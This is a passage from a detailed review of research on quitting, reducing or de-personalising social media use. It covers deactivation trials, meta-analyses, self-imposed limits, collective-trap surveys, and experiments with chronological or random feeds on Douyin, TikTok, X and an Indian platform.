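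Volunteers may also differ from other users. Baumer and colleagues acknowledge that people strongly opposed to Facebook may have been more likely to answer their questionnaire. In *Mindfully Scrolling*, Baym, Wagman and Persaud (2020) partly avoided this problem by studying written answers from a large random sample of American Facebook users whom researchers had paid to deactivate. These users had not left because they disliked Facebook, but they also described using it automatically, so habitual use is not something only committed quitters report.

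### Cutting back without leaving

Many people withdraw only partly. In 2012, one student deactivated Facebook two or three times during final exams and was happy to return afterwards. A researcher writing her dissertation had her husband change her password and log her in about once a week as a treat. Another participant set a browser to open a page of code whenever she typed Facebook's address. Someone else sent all her Facebook alerts to an email account she never opened, because she thought deactivating would only draw her back.

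Young adults in Käppi's interviews used similar methods. They made apps harder to reach, kept their phones at a distance, set limits on when and where they used social media, and tried to manage what the algorithm showed them. These measures often gave only temporary relief and took continual effort. Käppi concludes that self-control can feel fragile when the platform has the advantage.

Blocking an account or filtering a keyword, which a few of Vera and Ghosh's participants tried, changes the posts a person sees. Moving or deleting an app makes the feed harder to open but doesn't change how posts are ranked. Posting less may do neither. People who have done any of these things may all say in a survey that they have cut back, so their answers give little idea of how much less time they spend with recommendations.

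Some Americans have stayed on X but become passive. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) reports that Democratic voters led Republicans by about 45 percentage points in political posts on Twitter in 2020. By 2024 Republicans had a small lead. Some Democrats had left, but others still visited and posted far less, and a count of users would not show this second group's withdrawal.

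Some people want to leave but keep putting it off, which Baumer and colleagues call "lagging resistance". Participants who did this feared becoming isolated or missing events, or needed Facebook for work. One had joined only because her PhD adviser said it was the way to keep in touch. Several admired people who had quit and seemed to think they couldn't do the same. This comes close to personal helplessness, although some may have weighed what they would lose by leaving.

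### Why people return

People who leave often go back. Of the 127 people in the 2012 study who had left Facebook, 59 said they had returned. Almost half of those who deactivated their accounts went back, but very few of those who deleted them did. Deletion removes a person's data for good after two weeks, so anyone who returns after that has to start again. Deletion may also appeal mainly to people who are already sure they want to leave, in which case persuading a hesitant person to delete their account would not make them as likely to stay away as those who chose it themselves.

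Planned breaks often end early too. In a 2014 study of people who gave up Twitter for Lent, Sarita Schoenebeck found that 64 per cent stayed off for the full 40 days. In the 99-day Facebook campaign, 3,539 people answered the first survey after 33 days, and 22.6 per cent of them had already gone back. After 99 days, only 440 people answered, and 22.7 per cent of them had returned early. The campaign's true rates could be quite different, since most of those who took the pledge never answered, and people who had broken it may have been less willing to reply.

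The things people missed were a poor guide to whether they returned. In the first survey, those who wrote about missing photographs of friends and family had about 15 per cent lower odds of having gone back. People who described something like withdrawal had 38 per cent higher odds. For someone with the average 22.6 per cent chance of returning, that would raise the chance to about 29 per cent. One volunteer automatically reached for the letter "f" whenever they opened a browser.

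People who had checked Facebook often before the pledge were also more likely to return, while those in a better mood during the break were less likely to. Baumer and colleagues suggest that those who missed photographs may have seen them through a relative's account or met the people in them anyway. The results fit the idea that habit draws people back more than content does. However, participants described their experiences after they had returned or stayed away, and someone who gave in after a week has a reason to remember the urge as irresistible.

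Volunteers whose friends barely reacted to their absence had about 20 per cent lower odds of returning. Those who had come to think people watched them on Facebook tended to stay away, while those concerned with the impression they made tended to go back, possibly to manage it. People who rated their use of other social media as frequent were less likely to return, but those who wrote about using other platforms had about 45 per cent higher odds of returning. Other platforms may replace Facebook for some people but maintain the habit of checking for others.

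In the 2012 study, some people returned to Facebook for a particular purpose and used it only for that. One researcher had deleted her account but found that she couldn't do fieldwork in India without Facebook, so she opened a new account for research contacts only. Others came back after removing hundreds of friends. Scheppe and colleagues also found that participants behaved differently from one another after their break from Instagram. They identified a "boomerang effect", more conscious consumption and a re-evaluation of the platform.

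### How many people leave

The best recent American figures come from the American National Election Studies, which survey random samples of citizens. Törnberg compared the answers of 7,449 people in 2020 with those of 4,964 in 2024. The average number of platforms per person fell from 2.69 to 2.61. Given the margins of error he reports, this fall could be due to chance.

The share of people using no social media rose more clearly, by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and about 7 points among those aged 18 to 29, with little change in the age groups between. The share using many platforms also grew slightly, so changes in opposite directions offset each other in the average.

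These figures do not show how many people quit. The two surveys sampled different people, and most of the 18- to 20-year-olds of 2024 were too young to take part in 2020. Someone who turned 18 in 2022 and never opened an account adds to the rise in non-use without having quit. The figures also leave out reductions in use, since a person who cut back from three hours a day to ten minutes still counts as a user.

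Farooq and colleagues cite polls in which 45 per cent of American Facebook users said they were considering leaving in 2020, along with 34 per cent of Snapchat users and 32 per cent of Twitter users. All three platforms had lost some reach by 2024, but Facebook and YouTube were still the two largest. People who consider leaving may not go, and the same is true of those who reported an intention to quit in the surveys of fatigue.

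Headlines can also overstate the figures. SAN's *In 2025, Americans 'detoxed' from social media. In 2026, they're quitting altogether* cites an American Psychiatric Association poll in which about half of Americans said they had reduced their use in 2025, and more planned to do so in 2026. Reducing use could mean anything from deleting every account to checking Instagram a little less often. The number of social media users worldwide was still growing and reached 5.66 billion in 2025, according to figures Käppi cites.

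Dissatisfied users may stay for years. Fortune (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey from March 2026 in which 79 per cent of Gen Z TikTok users said they missed the app's early days. Libby Rodney, the polling company's chief strategy officer, said they still used the app every day and attributed this to habit. Users who miss the TikTok of 2020 might dislike what its algorithm now recommends, or they might miss being younger.

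Usage trends across platforms offer little support for the idea that algorithmic feeds are driving many people away. TikTok, which depends heavily on recommendations, gained users between 2020 and 2024, while Facebook, Snapchat, YouTube and Twitter lost them. These are net changes, though, so TikTok could have lost many people who disliked its feed and gained even more new users. On X, use fell sharply among Democratic voters and held up among Republicans, which suggests that politics and ownership mattered more than a general weariness with ranked feeds.

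### Moving to another platform

Someone who leaves one platform may spend just as much time on another. Participants in the study by Solomonik and colleagues had used an average of 5.3 platforms. The most common move, 9.5 per cent of the total, was from Facebook to Instagram, which belongs to the same company. The second most common was from MySpace to Facebook, and the third was from Facebook to its messaging app. *Do I stay or do I go* found that access to several platforms itself readily leads people to drop one for another. Some switched because a platform lacked features or seemed to be losing popularity, and others because their phones were short of storage.

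People who quit or restrict one app can switch to another within days. *Our class spent 10-days self-experimenting with social media use* (2025), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes students who removed or restricted one or two apps, such as TikTok and Snapchat, and quickly turned to another, although many had wanted to spend less time on social media overall. The students were few and chose their own restrictions, so the exercise illustrates this switching more than it measures it.

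Whether people who quit a platform get away from recommender systems depends on what they use instead. One person might replace Facebook with a group chat, which has no ranked feed, and another might replace it with TikTok. Each would appear in the usage figures as one fewer Facebook user.

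## Experiments in which people leave or cut back

People who quit a platform by choice may differ from those who stay in ways that affect their mood, so researchers randomly assign who leaves or cuts back. In most of these experiments, leaving or cutting back slightly improves wellbeing on average, though researchers disagree about how much, and some reviews find no clear benefit.

### The largest trial

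The largest of these experiments took place before the 2020 American presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports separate trials on Facebook and Instagram, run in partnership with researchers at Meta. Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users invited, 673,388 clicked on the invitation and 43,249 enrolled, agreeing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. The main analysis covers 19,857 of them, all of whom had been using Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day. On Instagram, 2.6 million invitations yielded 15,585 participants for the main analysis, with the same minimum for daily use.

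The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. The trial therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Since everyone took a break and knew the study was about deactivation, one group was less likely to report feeling better just to please the researchers. Participants could keep using Messenger and WhatsApp.

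Before and after the break, participants rated how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, from "never" (0) to "all of the time" (4). The researchers reversed the depression and anxiety scores, so that a higher score always meant a better emotional state, and combined the three into an emotional-state index. By the final survey, the one-week group had been back on the platform for at least five weeks.

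During the five extra weeks, 15 to 20 per cent of the six-week group used the platform on any given day, compared with about 90 per cent of the one-week group. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference in mood to estimate the effect of staying away completely. For Facebook, this raised the estimate from about 0.052 to 0.060 standard deviations.

| Improvement from five extra weeks away | Facebook | Instagram |
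|---|---|---|
| Emotional-state index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Happiness | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
| Depression | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Anxiety | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |
| p-value for the index | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| q-value for the index | 0.002 | 0.139 |

The p-values are calculated as if the index were the only outcome tested, but the researchers had 61 main outcomes, nearly all of them political. Even if deactivation had affected none of them, about three would probably have passed the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The q-value corrects for this. A researcher who accepts every result with a q-value up to 0.139 should expect about 14 per cent of them to be false. The Facebook result passes the 0.05 threshold the researchers set in advance, but the Instagram result does not. Someone interested only in mood could reasonably rely on the p-value instead, which would make the Instagram result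 look stronger. The effect on anxiety alone was indistinguishable from zero on both platforms.

These effects are small. On the original five-point scales, the six changes in happiness, depression and anxiety average 0.038 points. This is equivalent to one person in 26 moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often" while nobody else changed. Psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average. The improvement from leaving Facebook was about 22 per cent as large, and the improvement from leaving Instagram about 15 per cent as large.

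In *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025), the psychologist Christopher Ferguson argues that effects below 0.21 SD are hard to tell from statistical noise and that people start to notice a change only at about 0.41 SD. The trial is so large that chance is unlikely to explain the Facebook effect of 0.06 SD, but a slight bias in how people answered could, and recruiting more people would not remove that bias. Ferguson also points out that the three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety.

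Some groups may also have benefited more than the average. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD when they left Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over benefited more than younger people. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the differences between the four Instagram groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Heavy users did not benefit significantly more than light users on either platform, although they gave up more activity by leaving.

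The election might have made social media unusually unpleasant. The one-week groups' mood was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse in the final survey than at the start, and deactivation prevented more than half of this decline. If political posts were the main reason, politically engaged people should have gained more from leaving than others, but the trial found no significant difference.

### Where the freed time went

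About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track how they used their phones. Leaving Facebook reduced Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes, so about three-quarters of that time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. People spent a few more minutes a day on each of Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and web browsers.

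Many participants had switched from one ranked feed to others, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that the improvement mostly reflects differences between Facebook or Instagram and the apps that replaced them.

In an earlier experiment, people seemed to spend more of the freed time offline. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left reported watching more television alone and spending more time with friends and family. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

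The 2018 figures for offline time were self-reported, and people may not notice how often they open a different app instead. The pandemic may also have left people with fewer places to go in autumn 2020.

Many of the 2018 participants kept using Facebook much less after the payments ended. They also put a lower dollar value on it than before. Some may have lost the habit, and others may have found they missed it less than they expected.

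### Why reviews reach different results

Researchers have also pooled the results of many smaller experiments. Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction*, found no significant benefit in ten studies of people who gave up one or more platforms completely. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, included experiments in which people only cut back, and found a small improvement. So did *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026.

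| Review | Size | Outcome | Average effect, g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 studies, 4,674 people | Positive emotion | 0.03 (−0.11 to 0.16) |
| | | Negative emotion | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) |
| | | Life satisfaction | 0.03 (−0.17 to 0.22) |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles, 5,544 people | All measures of wellbeing | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 studies, 7,160 people | Depression | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32) |
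| | | Anxiety | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34) |
| | | Wellbeing | 0.36 (0.10 to 0.63) |

A negative figure for negative emotion means that people felt less of it. All the other positive figures are improvements.

The results differ less than they appear to. Burnell and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.17, which falls within Lemahieu and colleagues' interval for life satisfaction. That interval is based on ten studies, too few to rule out a benefit of that size.

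The reviews also cover different outcomes, since Lemahieu and colleagues left out depression and anxiety. Another review, published by Ferguson in 2024, found no overall effect. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, a post on the blog Shores of Academia, divided that review's 21 field experiments by outcome. The nine that measured depression or anxiety had an average effect of 0.22, and the other twelve averaged −0.03. The blog is fiercely critical of Ferguson and made this split after the results were known, so the pattern is only suggestive. In the 2020 trial, happiness improved more than depression or anxiety did, which is the opposite of what the blog's explanation predicts.

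Study design may matter more. Three of the ten studies that Lemahieu and colleagues included compared the same people before and after a break, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected the results. Burnell and colleagues included only randomised trials. Without the three before-and-after studies, Lemahieu and colleagues' estimate of the effect on positive emotion rose from 0.03 to 0.13, which was just statistically significant, while the effect on negative emotion hardly changed.

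Both the size of a study and the variation between studies affect how much each one counts. Lemahieu and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one experiment to another:

weight = 1 ÷ (sampling variance + variance of true effects)

For life satisfaction, they estimated the variance of true effects at 0.05. Each study's weight is 1 divided by the sum of that variance and the study's own sampling variance. A study of 80 people has a sampling variance of about 0.05, so its weight is about 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05) = 10. The 2018 Facebook experiment, with 2,813 people in their analysis, has a sampling variance of only about 0.0015, so its weight is about 19. It had 35 times as many participants but only about twice the weight, so its positive result had a limited influence on the average.

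*A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* explains that an average from this kind of model is the middle of a range of true effects, which may include both benefits and harms. For positive emotion, the estimates imply that most true effects lie between about −0.4 and 0.4, so a break could noticeably help people in one experiment and hurt them in another, even though the average is close to zero.

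More people completed the 2020 trial than took part in all the studies in either of the two reviews that found benefits, so neither review can include it. The trial's Facebook estimate of 0.060 SD is below the lower end of Burnell and colleagues' interval. One reason for the difference may be that small studies are easier to publish when they find an effect. According to Allcott and colleagues, seven earlier experiments with at least a week of abstinence had an average effect of 0.11 SD, and the largest effect, 0.47 SD, came from a study of just 140 people. But many small experiments restricted several platforms at once and recruited students, so their true effects could be larger.

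Cutting back might help more than leaving, because people keep some of the benefits of social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) pooled ten randomised trials and estimated that reducing use improved depression symptoms by 0.25 SD, after adjusting for publication bias. The effect was about twice as large in trials where people limited their use as in trials where they abstained, though the difference was not statistically significant.

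### Limits that people don't keep

In an influential 2018 study, Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked students to spend no more than 10 minutes a day on each of Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram. The students became less lonely, and those who had been very depressed became less depressed. *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes four studies in which Bradley, Howard and colleagues tried to replicate these results.

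The first three studies recruited 644 iPhone users under 30, who had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media. Most people in the limit groups were supposed to use it for no more than 30 minutes a day for three weeks. The limits did not meaningfully improve wellbeing. But of the 346 people in these groups who provided later data, only 10 per cent averaged under 30 minutes a day in any week.

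For the fourth study, the researchers recruited 229 young adults, raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with a limit did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two met it every day. The group with a limit did not use social media significantly less than the control group, and their wellbeing was no better.

These studies show that asking young adults to use social media less is a poor way to reduce their use. They provide much less evidence about the effects of actually cutting back. For example, if keeping to the limit improved wellbeing by 0.2 SD but only one person in ten kept to it, the group's average improvement would be 0.02 SD, far too small for a study of a few hundred people to detect.

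Motivation may explain why people benefited in other trials. In one that PsyPost describes, distressed young adults with a limit of one hour a day cut their use by half, or 78 minutes, and became less lonely. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025), also a study of young people with emotional distress, reports the improvements in its title. Andrea Howard, the senior researcher on the four failed replications, sees little reason to expect benefits for people who aren't especially motivated to change.

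Most participants in this research have been young adults, so it provides little evidence about children. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes British pilots in which 13- to 17-year-olds tried restrictions such as a limit of 15 minutes a day. The study was qualitative, so it is more useful for learning how teenagers experience a limit than for estimating the limit's average effect.

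### Expectations and withdrawal

People who leave Instagram for an experiment know they have left, and none of the studies that Lemahieu and colleagues reviewed kept participants unaware of what was being tested. Someone who believes that social media is bad for them may report feeling better after a week away because they expected to, and someone who expects to feel isolated may report feeling worse for the same reason.

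Taking part in an experiment can also change people's mood. In Hunt's experiment, anxiety and fear of missing out fell in both groups, including the one that used social media as usual. Hunt told The Hospitalist that this suggested people benefit from monitoring their own use. Without a control group, the time limit would have appeared to cause the whole improvement. The 2020 trial reduced this problem by having both groups take a break, but participants still knew how long their breaks were, and one group stood to earn $125 more.

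Short experiments may also measure people when they feel worst. Lemahieu and colleagues cite studies that measured boredom, craving and loneliness during breaks. If these feelings fade, a one-week trial could find no benefit even if a longer break would help. When Shores of Academia divided the experiments in Ferguson's review by length, the average effect was −0.18 for one-day breaks, 0.02 for one-week breaks and 0.20 for longer ones. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, also reanalysed Ferguson's data to examine the effect of length. The June 2026 preprint found larger improvements in depression in longer trials.

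Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Burnell and colleagues found no consistent effect of length, and Lemahieu and colleagues found none at all, though six of the ten studies in Lemahieu's analysis lasted a week. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes one experiment in which four weeks without social media had no effect on daily wellbeing, and another in which people limited themselves to 10 minutes a day for nine weeks without becoming happier. In the paper's own experiment, a week of restriction did not increase people's desire to use social media, although withdrawal should have increased it.

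Even nine weeks is short compared with the years people spend on these platforms. A person might need months to replace an online social life, and the benefits of a break might disappear once it stopped feeling new.

### Paid breaks and chosen limits

Paying people to stay off a platform gets some to leave who otherwise wouldn't, but it also affects who takes part. The 2020 trial included only people who would leave Facebook for $25 a week, so it left out those who valued it too highly to accept, whether they loved it or couldn't imagine stopping.

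*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) compares paying people to cut back with letting them set their own limits. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they let a random group set daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people had to choose it before the temptation arose.

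| | Paid to cut back | Able to set limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in daily use | 56 minutes (39%) | 22 minutes (16%) |
| Change in wellbeing | 0.09 SD | 0.04 SD (not significant) |

Six weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received them were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. Limits were optional, but 89 per cent of the people who could set them did. On average, people would pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

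Each hour of reduced use seems to have improved wellbeing by about the same amount whether people were paid to cut back or chose to limit their use. Dividing the change in wellbeing by the fall in use gives about 0.10 SD per hour for payment and 0.11 SD per hour for limits, although the second figure is very uncertain. In both groups, the main improvement was that people found it easier to concentrate. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

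The researchers then used an economic model to estimate how much people would use these apps if they had no self-control problems. They estimated the strength of habit from the lasting effect of payment, and the gap between people's plans and behaviour from their use of the limits. The model implies that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

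These results fit the Kleinberg model of impulsive scrolling, but they don't show that ranking caused the unwanted use. Web browsers have no single ranked feed, and a person could also overuse Facebook because of notifications or arguments with friends. The experiment took place before short video spread across most platforms, so the figure today could be higher.

### Staying because other people stay

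People have reasons besides poor self-control for using platforms they would be happier without. Someone might sensibly stay on Instagram because all their friends are there, while wishing that none of them were. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this among more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they might later offer a randomly chosen amount, but only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss a payment they would have been glad to take. The researchers then asked how much students would need if all the other participants at their university had been asked to deactivate too. Finally, they asked students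 to put a value on having all the participants, including themselves, deactivate.

| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The first and last rows seem to conflict, but they involve different alternatives. Set the value of a world without TikTok at zero. The average user is at −$24 while using TikTok along with everyone else. They would need $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without it must put them at

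−24 − 55 = −$79

Each person is better off staying on TikTok, even though the average user would prefer that nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. UNSW (2026) describes later theoretical work that compares the trap to a party people attend only because others are going.

Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave, so not all users are in the trap. The proportions depend on the question. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the research, reports that 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, which reverses the order of the two.

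The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to test whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies. People placed a positive value on everyone keeping their map apps, which makes that explanation less likely. The sample is a greater weakness, because only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

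Users who wanted a platform gone most often said they still used it because they feared missing out. This was the main reason for 76 per cent of them on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok. A chronological feed would probably do little to reduce this fear, since people who quit would still miss their friends' posts.

Participants in deactivation experiments left while most of their friends stayed, so the results include the downside of being left out. If a whole school left Instagram together, each student might gain more than a person who left alone.

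### What leaving takes away

Leaving a platform removes the ranked feed along with the posts, the endless scroll and contact with other people. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* notes that people who abstain may lose support, information and news of their offline communities. The ranking could therefore do more harm than a small overall benefit from leaving suggests. If the ranking lowered a person's wellbeing by 0.15 SD and contact with friends raised it by 0.10 SD, leaving would improve it by 0.05 SD. Leaving would produce the same gain for someone whose ranking had no effect but whose friends' posts lowered their wellbeing by 0.05 SD.

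Facebook's early history shows that a platform can do harm without a ranked feed. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, cited by Allcott and colleagues, used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005 to estimate its effect on students. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, at a time when Facebook had no news feed. Today's feeds could add to the harm or reduce it. To find out, researchers have to keep people on a platform and change how it selects posts. A trial on Douyin did this and also included a group who stopped using the app.

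## Experiments that switch off or replace personalised ranking

People usually spend less time on a feed once it stops being personalised, but there is much less evidence that they feel better. None of the main trials found a measurable improvement in mental health, although a study of Instagram's 2016 move to a ranked feed found that teenagers' mental health got worse.

The trials also differed in what replaced personalised ranking. TikTok's alternative feed shows popular videos, the one on an Indian platform showed random posts, and those on Facebook, Instagram and X showed posts in chronological order. A result for one of these feeds may not hold for the others.

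### Douyin without personalisation, and without Douyin

In a four-week trial on Douyin, researchers paid some people to switch off personalisation and others to stop using the app, and compared both with a control group. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports that people who switched off personalisation used Douyin less after the trial ended. They also said they worked or studied more efficiently, and had a lower opinion of Douyin.

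People who had given up the app did not use it significantly less afterwards, and their mental health was worse than the control group's. This result surprised the researchers and conflicts with most deactivation experiments, in which leaving a platform slightly improved people's mood. It also conflicts with Makarin and Mandile's view, in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2025), that causal research consistently finds social media harmful across platforms, methods and periods.

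The paper reports no such fall among people who kept the app without personalisation. If the difference is real, people who left the app lost something that an unpersonalised feed still provided, such as entertainment or videos to talk about with friends.

The results seem to come from an earlier run than the one Gao, Gao and colleagues planned for December 2024 and January 2025 in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*. Under their plan, participants were adults with Android or Huawei phones who had used Douyin in the past month. Participants in the group without personalisation had to log out and use the app as guests. Participants in that group and in the group told to stop using Douyin could each earn an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) for every week they complied.

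A program checked compliance by looking up participants' online status on Douyin eight times a day. It could not detect anyone in the no-use group who browsed as a guest, but participants also had to send weekly screenshots showing their time on each app. Each week they rated their loneliness, happiness, stress, anxiety, concentration and sleep from 1 to 10, and the researchers planned to add the six ratings together into one wellbeing score.

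As well as changing the ranking, logging out may cost users the accounts they follow, their messages and the ability to comment. Researchers running this kind of trial could therefore mistake the effect of losing contact with friends for an effect of the algorithm.

For outcomes measured every week, including wellbeing, the plan also clusters standard errors by week rather than by person. This treats one person's answers in different weeks as unrelated, although someone who is lonely one week will probably be lonely the next. The results could therefore look more certain than they are. If the earlier run used the same method, the evidence that mental health fell among people who left Douyin is weaker than it appears.

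### TikTok's European switch

In August 2023 TikTok announced that users in the European Union would be able to switch off personalisation. Tubefilter (2023) describes the option as part of TikTok's response to the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. With personalisation off, the For You page shows popular videos instead of videos chosen for the user.

Switching off personalisation may change only part of the feed. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) estimates that TikTok's algorithm draws on a user's known interests for 30 to 50 per cent of the first thousand videos it recommends. Many of the others might appear even with personalisation off. If so, a trial that switches it off would underestimate the effect of a fully personalised feed.

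A University of Amsterdam study, *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), followed 88 TikTok users through one week on the normal feed and a second week on a less personalised one. They answered a daily survey and sent screenshots of their usage data, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' estimates of their own use.

In the second week, participants opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They regulated their use better but enjoyed it less. The paper calls reducing personalisation a promising but currently limited way to tackle uncontrolled use.

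Everyone had the personalised feed first, so anything else that changed between the two weeks could have contributed to the results. Participants also knew that their feed had changed and may have guessed what the researchers expected. After a week of sending in screenshots, some may have started cutting back on their use even without the new feed. Hunt's 2018 experiment with students suggests this is possible, since anxiety fell even in the group that used social media as usual.

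Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025) report a larger trial, with 612 users in the EU, in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*. Switching off personalisation for two weeks reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* is a talk about what appears to be the same trial, given while it was under way. It describes 700 participants and a control group that used TikTok as normal.

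This trial had a control group, so its evidence is stronger than the Amsterdam study's. But if the trial began with 700 people, about one in eight is missing from the results. People who found the new feed unbearable may have been especially likely to drop out or switch personalisation back on.

Fewer people may have reported problematic use because a less interesting app is easier to put down. That would still help someone who wants to stop scrolling, but it wouldn't necessarily make them less depressed.

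Switching off personalisation may also have had good and bad effects that cancelled out. Participants felt that the algorithm adapted less to their preferences, which Masciantonio and Gugushvili call lower algorithm responsiveness. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, people who found the algorithm more responsive had better emotional wellbeing. If responsiveness improves wellbeing, reducing it could have offset the benefit of more controlled use. But the survey result could also arise because happier people think better of their feeds.

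### Random posts on an Indian platform

The largest experiment took place on a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million users. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, calls it TipTop, a pseudonym. TipTop gave 2 million randomly chosen users a feed of random posts and left the feeds of 6 million others unchanged.

The platform changed the feeds itself, so compliance was not a problem. Users had consented only through its terms of service, so the experiment included people who would never volunteer for a study, and users had little reason to behave as researchers expected.

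Over a month, people with random feeds spent 35 per cent less time on the platform. They viewed 14 per cent fewer posts, or about 212 instead of 247. If both figures describe the same users, the average time per post fell to

0.65 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.76

of its previous level. People left sooner, and they also spent about a quarter less time on each post they saw.

Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, which attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. The average user in the control group saw 19 of these in a month, and random feeds reduced the number by 27 per cent, to about 14. If people with random feeds had still viewed 247 posts, they would have seen about 16 toxic ones. Nearly half the reduction therefore came from viewing fewer posts, and the rest from a less toxic selection.

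The effect depended on how many toxic posts users had previously seen. Users who had seen the most saw about half as many as similar users in the control group. Those who had seen the fewest saw 13 toxic posts instead of 10, because the algorithm had been keeping some out of their feeds. Switching off personalisation could therefore bring back upsetting posts for someone who has trained a feed to leave them out.

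Users who had seen the most toxic posts also cut back most, viewing 23 per cent fewer posts of all kinds. In a follow-up survey of more than 8,000 users, this group reported spending more time on other platforms. Participants in the trial that paid Americans to leave Instagram likewise moved some of their time to other feeds.

The experiment is strong evidence that personalisation keeps people on a platform, but none of Kalra's main results concerns wellbeing.

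### Chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, these users used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Guess and colleagues were studying political attitudes, so their trial provides little evidence about wellbeing.

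Gauthier and colleagues measured wellbeing in an experiment on X. In the summer of 2023, they recruited Americans who used the platform at least several times a month and randomly assigned them to its algorithmic or chronological feed. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and returning for a second survey, which 4,965 people completed after about seven weeks.

About 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. A smaller group installed a browser extension that recorded which feed they had open, and 89 per cent of them were using their assigned feed.

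Gauthier and colleagues could test switching both to and from the chronological feed, because 24 per cent of participants had been using it before the experiment. They combined survey answers on topics such as life satisfaction into an index of low wellbeing. The table reverses the index's sign, so a negative number means people felt worse.

| Change of feed | Participants | Engagement | Wellbeing | Approximate 95% interval for wellbeing |
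|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological to algorithmic | 1,206 | +0.14 SD | −0.03 SD | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Algorithmic to chronological | 3,759 | −0.06 SD | −0.01 SD | −0.05 to 0.03 |

The participant numbers include the comparison group, who kept their original feed. The intervals are calculated from the published p-values. Only the rise in engagement was statistically significant. Neither change of feed had a clear effect on wellbeing.

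In the experiment by Milli and colleagues, engagement-based ranking made Twitter users angrier and more anxious. That experiment measured reactions to individual tweets, not satisfaction with life, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

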